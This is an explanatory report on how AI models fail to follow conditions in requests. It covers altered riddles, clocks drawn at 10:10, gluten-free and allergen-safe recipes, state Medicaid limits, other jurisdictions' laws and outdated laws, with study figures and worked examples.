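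Memory seems to be involved. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the better it did on that riddle and the worse it did on the altered version. In the statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in recall raised the odds of a right answer by 43% on the original and cut them by 24% on the altered version.

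But memory doesn't make the error inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet on the altered versions Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%. So at least one model from early 2026 had largely stopped making this mistake, while GPT-5.4, at 44%, had not. The others might also have done better with reasoning on.

Looking for a trick is arguably sensible, since most questions that sound like riddles are riddles, and someone who writes "Monday" may have misremembered the joke. Fascendini and colleagues accept that the habit may be statistically rational, but argue that the models still don't check whether a given question needs it. Their argument is stronger for anyone who meant what they typed. Given the objection, a better response would be to answer the question as written and also mention the famous version.

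### Clocks at ten past ten

Watch advertisements nearly always show the hands at 10:10, and image generators tend to draw clocks the same way. Clocks make a good test because the position of the hands is either right or wrong.

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, ran it on 52 image models in October 2026. Each picture had to contain three clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in three ways:

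- With the times in digits, all three clocks were right in 34% of the images, and a quarter of all the clocks still showed 10:10.
- With the position of each hand described in words, all three were right in 30%.
- With that description plus a simple drawing of the dials, all three were right in 75%.

The averages hide very large differences between models.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when no time is given (of 27) | Images fully right, digits (of 9) | Images fully right, with drawing (of 9) |
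|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

Two OpenAI models, GPT 2.5 Sunburst and GPT 2.5 Flare, drew every requested time in every image, including when Cazzaniga repeated the test on a second platform. They have solved the problem, at least for these three times, and Seedream 5 Pro nearly has. Several other current models got no images fully right from text alone.

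The table also shows that the strength of a model's default doesn't by itself determine whether it fails. Seedream 5 Pro strongly defaults to 10:10 but doesn't keep to it when asked for another time, while Ideogram 4.5 has hardly any such default and still can't draw the time from text. The model also has to turn "2:35" into the angles of two hands. In six images from a trial run, it printed the requested time on the dial or in a date window but left the hands at 10:10, so it had plainly recognized the digits as text. MAI Image 2.5 went from none right to all nine when it had a drawing to follow, so it could draw the hands correctly and failed only at converting words into angles.

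When models fail, they often produce something close to the usual picture. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found that the times on clocks from several existing generators clustered around a few common positions, especially near 10:10. Imprecision alone would instead put the hands slightly to either side of the requested time.

The other well-known example is a wine glass filled to the brim, which generators tend to draw half full, as in ordinary photographs. Cazzaniga mentions it but didn't test it. The clock results don't show how generators would do on this task, because drawing a full glass doesn't require working out angles.

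### A Jamaican version of couscous

In *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026) asked eight open models for recipes. Some requests were for a dish as its own country makes it, and others were for another country's version, such as a Jamaican take on Moroccan couscous. The researchers asked for a list of ingredients, followed by instructions that use only those ingredients.

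All the models had trouble using the ingredients they had just listed, especially when asked for a cultural variation, where the share of properly used ingredients fell below 20% for some models. The recipes also drifted towards the same few ingredients whatever the country, such as onion, garlic, salt, oil and flour, and towards vague entries like "salt to taste" in place of a particular pepper or flour. Human cooks who adapted the same dishes kept nearly all the core ingredients.

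The drift towards generic ingredients fits the idea that common recipes pull on uncommon ones. The figures for listed ingredients are harder to interpret. The researchers used a strong repetition penalty of 1.4 to stop the models from repeating themselves, but a recipe has to repeat an ingredient's name to use it in the instructions. The penalty could have caused much of the problem by itself, although it doesn't obviously explain why variations came out worse. The eight models, which include Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2, are also fairly old, and two of them wrote very poor recipes throughout.

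### Common answers or weak negation?

There are two main explanations for these failures. One is that the usual answer appeared so often in training that an instruction can't easily displace it. The other is that a model responds more strongly to the thing an instruction names than to the "not" in front of it, so a ban can also prompt the model to use what it forbids. If frequency is the cause, models should also fail on unusual requests that contain no negation. If weak negation is the cause, they should sometimes produce a forbidden word that they would hardly have used otherwise.

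The clock results are good evidence that frequency matters. A request for 2:35 contains no negation and doesn't mention 10:10, yet a quarter of the clocks showed 10:10. The cowboy who leaves on Monday is similar evidence, as is the finding that reciting a riddle well correlates with failing its altered version. In Rana's experiment, the instruction always contained a negation, so something other than the negation must explain the rise from 5% to 44%, and semantic pressure is the obvious candidate.

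Separate evidence supports weak negation. In Rana's lowest pressure range, which covers 1,004 prompts, the expected word had less than a 20% chance of appearing. On 62 of these prompts, it became the model's most likely answer after the instruction forbade it. Frequency can't easily explain why a ban would make an unlikely word more likely. The search systems described earlier show a related effect when they rank documents about an excluded thing higher because the query names it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) also studies this kind of rebound in language models, using about 5,000 prompts, but it measures the probabilities of forbidden words and not the text that models write.

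Frequency looks like the bigger factor in the number of failures, at least in Rana's data. Low-pressure prompts account for 62 of the 624 failures and high-pressure prompts for 438. Those counts depend on how Rana chose the prompts, but the failure rates show the same pattern, at 6% for low-pressure prompts and 49% for high-pressure ones. Frequency is also the more natural explanation for a request like gluten-free bread, because the request names gluten but the error is wheat flour, which it never mentions.

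Frequency only partly explains these failures. About half of the high-pressure prompts succeeded, Seedream 5 Pro departs from its usual clock when asked, and Gemini 3.1 Pro can recite many of the riddles yet still answers most of the altered ones correctly. A common answer makes an instruction harder to follow, but success also depends on how well the model processes the instruction.

One could separate the two explanations by phrasing the same requirement as a ban and as a positive request, then comparing the results at equal pressure. Rana suggests wordings that avoid naming the forbidden word, such as banning all cities instead of "Paris", but hasn't tested them. If weak negation is the cause, these wordings should help most on low-pressure prompts, where the ban itself seems to put the word into the answer.

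## Gluten-free and allergen-free food

A model that leaves out wheat flour can still get a gluten-free recipe wrong. Every ingredient must be gluten-free, and some common ingredients are not obvious sources of gluten. Most soy sauce contains wheat. Malt vinegar is made from barley, and some brands of Worcestershire sauce contain malt vinegar.

### Checking a recipe line by line

Suppose someone with coeliac disease asks for a gluten-free recipe for sticky pork ribs, and a chatbot returns a recipe with these ten ingredients:

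| Ingredient | Source of gluten | What the cook should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pork ribs | None | Keep |
| Garlic | None | Keep |
| Brown sugar | None | Keep |
| Smoked paprika | None in the pure spice | Keep |
| Cornflour | None, since it comes from maize | Keep |
| Soy sauce | Usually wheat | Replace with a tamari labelled gluten-free |
| Malt vinegar | Barley | Replace with cider vinegar |
| Worcestershire sauce | Malt vinegar in some brands | Read the label |
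| Tomato ketchup | Malt vinegar in some brands | Read the label |
| Stock cube | Wheat or barley in some brands | Read the label |

(Little gluten survives in malt vinegar, and guidance on it differs between countries, but a careful recipe for someone with coeliac disease leaves it out.)

The ingredient list has no bread, pasta or wheat flour, so someone skimming it would think the recipe is gluten-free. A search for the word "flour" would flag the cornflour, which is safe, and miss the soy sauce, which usually contains wheat. This recipe is much easier to fix than one for a wheat loaf, but only if the cook knows which ingredients to replace.

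A typical recipe has about ten ingredients. In *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026) counted an average of 10.08 across 233 recipes. If a model judges each ingredient correctly with probability *r*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right with probability *r*¹⁰, which is about 90% when *r* is 0.99 and 60% when *r* is 0.95.

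Nearly all the risk in this recipe comes from the five bottled or packaged seasonings at the bottom of the table, because hardly any model will be wrong about an ingredient like garlic. A model that judged each of those five correctly 90% of the time, and made no other mistakes, would still get about four in ten such recipes wrong.

### Three causes of the same mistake

The soy sauce could be in the recipe for any of three reasons:

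- *The model ignored the condition.* It wrote its ordinary recipe for ribs, and would have written the same one without the words "gluten-free" in the request.
- *The model didn't know what soy sauce contains.* It kept out the wheat it recognized, but if someone asked whether soy sauce contains wheat, it would answer no.
- *The model knew but didn't check.* It would answer that question correctly, yet it didn't apply the answer to the recipe.

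Two extra prompts can roughly separate these causes. One repeats the request without the condition, and the other asks about the ingredient alone.

*Sparks of Artificial General Recommender (AGR)* (2023) includes a conversation in which a user told ChatGPT about a severe nut allergy, then mentioned liking walnuts and peanut butter and asked for restaurants to match. ChatGPT suggested some. When the user asked whether those foods count as nuts, it said yes and advised avoiding them, so it had the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it in its recommendations. The test is a little unfair because the user had just asked for the forbidden foods, but a good reply would have pointed out the conflict.

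In a newer example, the allergy itself seems to have been missing from the model's reasoning. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tests systems that store facts about a user for later conversations. One of them, xMemory, answered a direct query correctly but didn't apply the user's known tree-nut allergy to an indirect request about macarons. When the researchers put the allergy into its context, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini warned that classic macarons contain almond flour and suggested nut-free meringue sandwich cookies instead.

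Lack of knowledge matters more when the condition is a disease with a complicated diet. In *FAM-Bench*, Mao, Medisetti and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether recipes suited people with one or two of 13 health conditions. The models also had to name the ingredients behind each verdict, and they averaged 30.3 out of 100 on this part. Telling them to work through a checklist step by step barely changed the score (30.0), but giving them lists of helpful and harmful foods raised it to 52.3.

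That looks more like a lack of knowledge than carelessness. But the researchers built the answer key from the same lists, so some of the gain may come from learning how the lists classify foods. They also switched off the models' built-in reasoning. And it is much less clear which foods suit someone with high blood pressure than whether soy sauce contains wheat.

Asking the same model several times is a poor way to make up for missing knowledge. Izzard and colleagues point out that repeated answers from one model share its mistakes, so agreement among them doesn't show that they are right.

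### Diets and menus that models wrote

In January 2023, researchers in Poland asked ChatGPT for 56 diets for imaginary people with food allergies, and a dietitian assessed the results. Their study, *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT* (2023), found the chatbot "generally accurate" but capable of producing harmful diets. Paweł Niszczota, who led the research, told Fox News that four of the 56 diets (7.1%) included a forbidden allergen. The error was almond milk in a nut-free diet.

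The 7.1% understates the danger for people with nut allergies. If the diets were split evenly among the study's 14 allergens, only four would be nut-free, plus any that excluded both nuts and a second allergen. Four failures among so few would be a very high rate. The critical safety flags proposed by Ruíz Núñez are meant to expose this kind of problem, which an average across all allergens hides.

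Almond milk has the nut in its name. A likely explanation for the error is that writing about restricted diets usually presents almond milk as a safe choice. Allergy & Asthma Network's *Safe Food Substitutions for Top 9 Food Allergens* suggests six replacements for people allergic to cow's milk, of which three are made from nuts (almond, cashew and macadamia milk) and three are not (coconut, oat and rice milk).

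A substitution that satisfies one restriction can easily break another. *Large Language Models as Sous Chefs* (2023) reports that when GPT-3 was given only the title "low-fat and dairy-free clam chowder", it tended to use coconut milk, which is dairy-free but high in fat. When the prompt also included the original ingredients, GPT-3 correctly used soy or rice milk. In the ribs recipe, gluten-free tamari would solve the wheat problem but still be dangerous for someone allergic to soy.

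ChatGPT did better on a gluten-free menu. *Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Providing Information* (Altınok, Sümer Coşar and Altınok, 2026) describes a 2023 conference abstract by Jansson-Knodell and colleagues in which ChatGPT wrote a 75-item weekly menu. A registered dietitian confirmed that every item was gluten-free.

This is good evidence that even an early chatbot could follow the condition. But the result can't rule out an error rate of a few per cent. If 4% of items contained gluten, all 75 would still be gluten-free about 5% of the time (0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 0.05). A menu can also rely on foods that never contain gluten, such as rice, eggs and fruit, whereas a request for bread or sticky ribs requires the model to replace an ingredient.

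Later studies of generated diets have found foods that look reasonable but are wrong for the patient. *Med-Diet*, which presents a system for planning diets for chronic diseases, also tested general-purpose models. GPT-4o occasionally recommended kelp soup, which is high in iodine, for patients with an overactive thyroid, and Llama-3.3-70B recommended seafood high in purines for patients with gout.

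Other recent work mostly evaluates nutrition. *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* includes meal plans from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a hormonal condition. All six Gemini plans provided too little energy. *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets* also found generated meal plans too low in energy, and calls research on the topic "extremely scarce".

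None of these results measures how often a current model, asked for a gluten-free or nut-free recipe, returns one that contains gluten or nuts. The 2023 error rate is far too old to use as an estimate, and one good answer about macarons isn't enough to calculate a rate. Even with no failures, a test would need about 300 recipes to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1%. It should also favour dishes that normally contain the excluded ingredient, such as gluten in dishes made with soy sauce, because a dish like fruit salad is gluten-free anyway.

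### Questions about coeliac disease

Much of the newer research on gluten evaluates explanations instead of recipes. In early 2025, Bertin, Branchi and colleagues (2025) put 20 questions to ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 for *Efficacy of Large Language Models in Providing Evidence-Based Patient Education*. Four gastroenterologists and two dietitians rated every answer without knowing which model wrote it. They flagged misinformation in 13.3% of ratings for Gemini, 23.3% for ChatGPT and 24.2% for Claude.

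The Celiac Disease Foundation reports these figures as the share of responses containing errors, but they are shares of individual expert ratings, with six ratings per answer. The experts also often disagreed about what counted as misinformation. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.05 and 0.19, depending on the model.

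The experts agreed much more on a question about preventing cross-contamination in the kitchen. Five of the six flagged misinformation in Claude's answer, five in Gemini's and three in ChatGPT's. Average accuracy on this question was between 3.00 and 3.33 out of 5, compared with at least 4.33 for "What is celiac disease?" Claude, for instance, presented colour-coding as enough separation and didn't properly explain why some equipment has to be kept apart. Cross-contamination matters for recipes too, since a dish made only from safe ingredients can still pick up gluten from a shared chopping board.

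The result also depends on who grades the answers. On the five questions about diet, gastroenterologists gave the models average accuracy scores of 4.2 to 4.6, while dietitians gave them 3.1 to 3.5. Bertin and colleagues suggest that dietitians notice missing practical detail because they deal with labels, kitchens and restaurants every day. Human experts also make mistakes. In surveys cited in the paper, nearly a fifth of healthcare professionals wrongly believed that pseudocereals, such as quinoa and buckwheat, contain gluten.

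In August 2025, Altınok and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot with 40 questions in Turkish about coeliac disease in children. They rated 35 of ChatGPT's answers as fully accurate, compared with 28 each for Gemini and Copilot. One question was whether the diet forbids only wheat or also barley and rye. ChatGPT got full marks, but Gemini and Copilot gave incomplete answers, which is worrying because malt vinegar is made from barley. Copilot's answers also included the claim that drinking plenty of water helps to remove gluten from the body.

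These scores can't be converted into a failure rate for recipes. A model might explain cross-contamination badly and still write a gluten-free recipe. It might also state the facts correctly and still recommend the wrong food, as ChatGPT did when it recommended places that serve walnuts and then correctly identified walnuts as nuts.

### Judging food that already exists

Systems seem to do best when they are given a list of ingredients and only have to check it against the dietary restriction. According to epocrates' *AI app achieves near-perfect accuracy in gluten-free food checks* (2025), a synopsis of a study by Samaan and colleagues, a smartphone app classified 100 packaged foods with 99% accuracy and their 1,884 ingredients with 99.8% accuracy. Dietitians confirmed 64 of the products as gluten-free, but 40 of those had no gluten-free label, so a shopper who relied on labels would have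 missed them.

With about 19 ingredients per product, independent errors at that rate would leave about 96% of products with no mistakes. The app did better than this, perhaps because some mistakes didn't affect the verdict. For example, misjudging the malt extract in a biscuit doesn't change the verdict if the app has already flagged the wheat flour. The result suggests that recognizing gluten in an ingredient list is largely solvable, but it doesn't show whether a model would leave those ingredients out of a recipe it was writing.

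A database can identify gluten-free recipes so that a language model doesn't have to recognize gluten itself. *KERL* (Mohbat and Zaki, 2025) describes a recommender built on a collection of over a million recipes, many tagged with labels such as "vegan" or "gluten-free". The system first retrieves recipes with the requested tag. A small language model trained for this task then picks the ones that also fit the user's preferred and excluded ingredients and nutrient limits.

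| Diet tag | Test questions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 314 | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| Egg-free | 124 | 0.982 | 0.951 | 0.966 |
| Nut-free | 13 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| Gluten-free | 187 | 0.992 | 0.779 | 0.873 |
| Dairy-free | 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Precision is the share of recommended recipes that met all the conditions, recall is the share of suitable recipes that the system found, and F1 combines the two. The gluten-free score was low mainly because the system left out suitable recipes. The low score doesn't show that the system had trouble with gluten, since every candidate already had the gluten-free tag. The test couldn't detect incorrect tags.

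The dairy-free score is based on three questions, so it means very little. The paper's appendix also gives a higher F1 for gluten-free recipes (0.966), but that row matches the egg-free row on all four measures, so it is probably a copying error.

A model can recognize what is in a dish and still give bad advice about it. For *OmniFood-Bench*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed six models food photographs and asked about the cooking method, ingredients, portion sizes and nutrients. The models then chose between normal intake, controlled intake and avoidance for people with high blood lipids, obesity, kidney disease or diabetes. GPT-5.1 identified the cooking method in 79% of photographs of homemade food, but its advice was right only 30% to 46% of the time, depending on the condition. Across all six models, advice accuracy ranged from 20% to 46%, while random guessing would average 33%.

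Two of the errors had different causes. When shown sweet and sour pork, GPT-5.1 named the dish and its main ingredients but missed most of the sugar in the glaze. It estimated about 30 grams of carbohydrate when the dish had over 80, then recommended a moderate portion to someone with diabetes. Better information about the glaze might have fixed that advice. Gemini 3 Flash correctly estimated that a burger was high in fat but still didn't tell a patient with high blood lipids to avoid it.

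The low scores probably overstate how hard it would be to apply known facts about gluten. The correct advice in this test depends on numerical cut-offs, so a model can know that a burger is fatty and still draw the line between "controlled" and "avoid" in a different place from the test. Advice about wheat-based soy sauce for someone with coeliac disease doesn't require that distinction, because even a moderate portion is unsuitable.

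## Answers that apply the wrong jurisdiction's rules

The answer to a legal question can depend on the state. For example, states set many of the limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, so the amount a parent can earn and still qualify differs greatly between Texas and Connecticut.

States express Medicaid income limits as a percentage of the federal poverty level, which in 2025 was $26,650 a year for a family of three. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on the programme, lists the limit for parents as 11% in Texas and 133% in Connecticut in its table *Medicaid Income Eligibility Levels as a Percentage of the Federal Poverty Level* (2026). For a family of three, that is about $2,900 a year in Texas and $35,400 in Connecticut.

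The place determines which rule applies, and a system can get it wrong in two ways. It may give another place's rule even though the request names the place and so provides the information needed to choose the right rule, as when a tenant in Oregon gets California's notice period. Or the request may name no place and the system may assume one, as when someone in Germany asks in English about unemployment insurance and gets an answer about the American system. In this second case, even a system that can state every country's rules correctly can only guess, ask, or state which place its answer covers.

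### Another state's Medicaid limit

The most detailed evidence on named places comes from a test of Medicaid limits. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked three questions about each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, which makes 51 jurisdictions and 153 items. Only the name of the state changed. The questions covered three quantities:

- *Pregnancy*: the highest income limit for pregnancy coverage under Medicaid or the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), a related programme for families who earn too much for Medicaid.
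- *Infant*: the highest limit for a child under one in either programme.
- *Parent*: the published limit for parents and other relatives who look after a child.

Each question defined its quantity exactly, because the same limit can be given as two different numbers. Federal rules can allow an applicant's income to exceed the published limit by 5 percentage points, so a published limit of 300% is 305% in practice. Feng's questions included the extra 5 points in the limits for pregnancy and infants but not in the limits for parents.

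Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item twice, in separate requests. They had no web search or other tools, and Feng switched extended reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. The results therefore measure what the models recall, and a chatbot that can look up the limit may do much better.

Feng put each answer into the first of these categories that fitted:

1. unreadable
2. correct
3. the right limit with the 5 points handled the other way
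4. the asked state's own value from an earlier year, back to 2018
5. a federal figure (100%, 133% or 138%)
6. another state's current value
7. none of these

The order matters because one number can fit several categories. An answer counts as another state's only if it matches neither a value from the state asked about nor a federal figure. Feng also required both answers to be identical, to screen out one-off guesses.

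| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct both times | 56 | 74 |
| Right limit, 5 points handled the other way | 11 | 6 |
| Same state, earlier year | 22 | 16 |
| Federal figure | 8 | 6 |
| Another state's current value | 10 | 25 |
| No match | 11 | 15 |
| The two answers differed | 35 | 11 |

GPT's count for other states' values is higher partly because its answers were more consistent. Claude's two answers to an item differed more often, and items with differing answers couldn't count. When Feng counted every item where either answer was another state's value, the totals were 27 for Claude and 34 for GPT, a difference that could easily be chance.

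The clearest case is New Mexico. When asked for the state's income limit for infants, GPT gave 405%, but the correct figure is 305%. In *Medicaid and CHIP Income Eligibility Limits for Children*, a table from the health policy organization KFF, only New York has a 405% limit. Someone who only checked whether a 405% limit exists would therefore miss the error. For a family of three, the correct limit is about $81,300 a year and the wrong one about $107,900, so a family earning $95,000 might apply for coverage it can't get. The answer is a hallucination even in the narrow sense, because it is false about New Mexico.

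### Tracing a wrong number to its source

Most cases are less clear than New Mexico. When asked for the parent limit in Oklahoma, Claude gave 41%, but the correct figure is 31%. The answer matches Iowa's limit, which suggests the same mistake, but it also matches Oklahoma's own limit in 2018, so it counts as out of date under Feng's order of categories. The match with Iowa also depends on which year's table is used. MACPAC's *Medicaid Income Eligibility Levels as a Percentage of the Federal Poverty Level* (2024) gives Iowa's limit a year earlier as 44%.

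Coincidences like this are common because many states have limits in the same range. In MACPAC's 2025 figures, 23 of the 50 whole numbers from 11 to 60 are some state's parent limit. Also counting each limit plus 5 points brings the total to 36 of 50, so a model that picked a whole number in this range at random would usually match a state.

Feng's count falls sharply as the checks get stricter:

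| When a wrong answer counts as another state's | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever it equals another state's value | 37 | 47 |
| Unless it is the asked state's own value with the 5 points handled the other way, or in one of three editions of the data book | 16 | 32 |
| Unless it is the asked state's value in any edition from 2018 to 2024 (the main count) | 10 | 25 |
| Unless it appears anywhere in the asked state's rows of the data book | 8 | 15 |

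The last check matters because a state's rows also contain its limits for other groups of people. If a model is asked about infants and gives the state's limit for older children, it has mixed up the groups, even if the number matches another state's infant limit.

Some answers that pass the main check are still doubtful. For pregnancy in Indiana, Claude gave 218%, which is Kentucky's limit and was never Indiana's between 2018 and 2025. But MACPAC's *Medicaid and CHIP Income Eligibility Levels* (2026) lists Indiana's limit as 208%, and adding the 5 points twice also gives 218%. Feng's check accounts for a model that leaves out the 5 points, but not for one that adds them twice.

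To show that an answer belongs to another place, a researcher needs a full record of the right place's current and past answers and the ways people write them. Even then, matching another place's value doesn't prove that the answer came from there. A match is good evidence for a rare value like 405%, but almost no evidence for 205%, which is the upper limit for children in five states.

Feng also tested whether models carry facts from one state to another. If they do, a value that a model gives correctly for one state should appear more often as a wrong answer for other states. Neither model showed a significant effect, but only 35 states had a unique value to trace, so the test could have missed a real effect.

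### Matching conclusions to legal systems

A model may have learned the rules of several places and still apply one place's rules to another. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the 16-year-old may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

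The researchers chose 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law and wrote seven sets of facts for each. These 385 sets of facts produced 6,149 questions of three types. The first type names one place and asks for the right conclusion. The second offers complete sets of conclusions for all three places and asks which set is right. The third asks the model to match each place to its conclusion from a pool of candidates.

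| Model | One named place | Choose the right set | Match all three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognize plausible legal conclusions without reliably connecting them to the right legal system. The scores for each jurisdiction support this better for some models than for others. GPT-5.6 matched China correctly in 47.6% of questions, California in 46.6% and Germany in 50.7%, and got all three right in 43.7%. When it failed a question, it usually got all three wrong, averaging about 2.75 wrong matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores show the same pattern. A model that confused German law with Californian law should often still get China right, so these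 two models may have had trouble with the task's format.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Max averaged only about 1.3 wrong matches per failed question, which looks more like confusion about the law. Their scores fell by 12 and 28 points between the second and third tasks, and those drops are probably a better measure of the problem. (Some errors may not be swaps, because the pool also contains conclusions that are wrong in other ways.)

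The near-perfect scores in the first column partly reflect how the researchers built the test. They kept a question only if three other language models agreed on the answer, which removed many hard or disputed questions. The tested models also chose from a list, whereas Feng's had to produce an exact number. These differences may explain why the same kind of system can almost always apply German contract law in one test and get most states' parent limits wrong in the other. When the request names the place, the harder part seems to be recalling the details of its rules.

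### Places that models know less well

Models reproduce the laws of some places more accurately than those of others. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts, removed any sign of where they happened, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three models to answer each question, cite a relevant law and summarize it. Two lawyers then compared each summary with the text of the law.

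| Place | Any error | Major error | Any error, housing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 54.7% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61.3% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 78.7% |

In Sydney, the error rate also depended on whether the law was national or local. Responses that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, contained errors 39% of the time. All 32 responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in the state of New South Wales, contained an error. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about smaller jurisdictions because less text about them exists, though they couldn't inspect the training data.

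The models date from late 2024, so the rates are out of date, and a minor error could be as small as citing the wrong subsection. The study didn't test whether the wrong summaries described another jurisdiction's law. But the gap between jurisdictions persists in newer work. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), three models cited the right article of the European Union's data protection law for 94% to 100% of direct questions, but the right article of Saudi Arabia's for only 6.5% to 40%. Most of the wrong answers about Saudi law were confident and specific. Checking whether those article numbers belong to the European law would show how often a well-known law replaces a less familiar one.

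### When the request names no place

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's rules models apply when a prompt doesn't specify a place. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", each in English and Mandarin Chinese. Four models from American developers and three from Chinese developers answered each prompt under three instructions, producing 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each response used. A second person labelled 150 responses and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

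| Instruction to the model | English prompts answered with US rules | Chinese prompts answered with China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Answer "directly and concisely" | 25.2% | 45.2% |
| "Give only one answer" | 74.5% | 53.3% |

With English prompts, the models mostly compared several countries or described general principles unless they were told to give a single answer. With Chinese prompts, they used China's rules about half the time, whichever instruction they were given. The language of the prompt mattered more than where the model was developed. When told to give one answer, the Chinese-developed models used US rules for 81% of English prompts.

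These figures don't show how often people get the wrong country's rules in practice. Many people who write in Chinese live in China, so guessing the country from the language gives them the right rules. Real questions also contain clues that these prompts leave out, such as a currency or the name of a government office. But the guess fails for the people least able to notice the error, such as recent immigrants who write in Chinese because it is easier and don't yet know how their new country's system works.

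Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location, or stating at the start which country the answer covers. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) give the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. A poor answer gives one deadline as if it applied everywhere, while a better one explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease and the date of the notice. They also rate a flat refusal to discuss housing law poorly.

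Asking for the location makes most sense when the rules differ from place to place, since people may find repeated questions tiresome.

### Outdated law

The correct rule depends on the date as well as the place. In Feng's study, Claude answered 22 items with the correct state's value from an earlier year, more than twice as often as it gave another state's value. Of the outdated answers, 12 of Claude's 22 and 13 of GPT's 16 were about parents. Some states set the limit for parents in dollars, so the equivalent percentage of the poverty level changes whenever that level does. For example, a limit of $8,000 is 40% of a poverty level of $20,000, but only 32% if the level rises to $25,000. A model that learned the older percentage would then give an outdated answer even though the state hadn't changed its dollar limit.

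Laws that change after a model's training cause a similar problem. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) describe a German tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter in January 2025. Without outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of 115 questions about such recent changes. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have done about as well or better. Web search raised the figure only to 47%, while giving the model the law in force on the relevant date raised it to 83%.

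Models can also apply a new law to events governed by an earlier one. A Chinese court hearing a case in 2023 may still have to apply the law that preceded the 2021 Civil Code if the events happened in 2016. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese court judgments from the years after the code took effect to score nine models on how well they chose the relevant provisions in the right version. All nine scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when the earlier law did.

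Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of this gap. When Huang and colleagues showed the models single provisions and asked whether each came from the new code or the earlier law, the models answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. They had the relevant fact and didn't apply it, like the chatbot that recommended walnuts to someone with a nut allergy. A short hint about how laws apply over time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from about 2% to between 10% and 13%.

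## Constraints the request leaves unstated

The facts of a legal case usually include the date that decides which version of a law applies, but other requests omit the deciding condition entirely. In the best-known example, which spread online in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there.

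Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to a post of 15 February on the social network Mastodon, whose author had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four said to walk. (The question may be slightly older. Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many AI models, reports that people were already sharing screenshots of wrong answers in early February.)

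In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the car wash question to the models through Opper's gateway and required each one to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 models chose driving, the correct answer. Over ten tries each, five models chose it every time, 15 some of the time, and 33 never. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were right every time, GPT-5 seven times out of ten, and GPT-5.2 never. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose driving, so people also get the question wrong, though less often than most of the models did.

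Nearly all the wrong answers recommended walking because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. A few came close to recognising that the car has to be at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, suggested walking there and then driving the car through, although the car was still at home.

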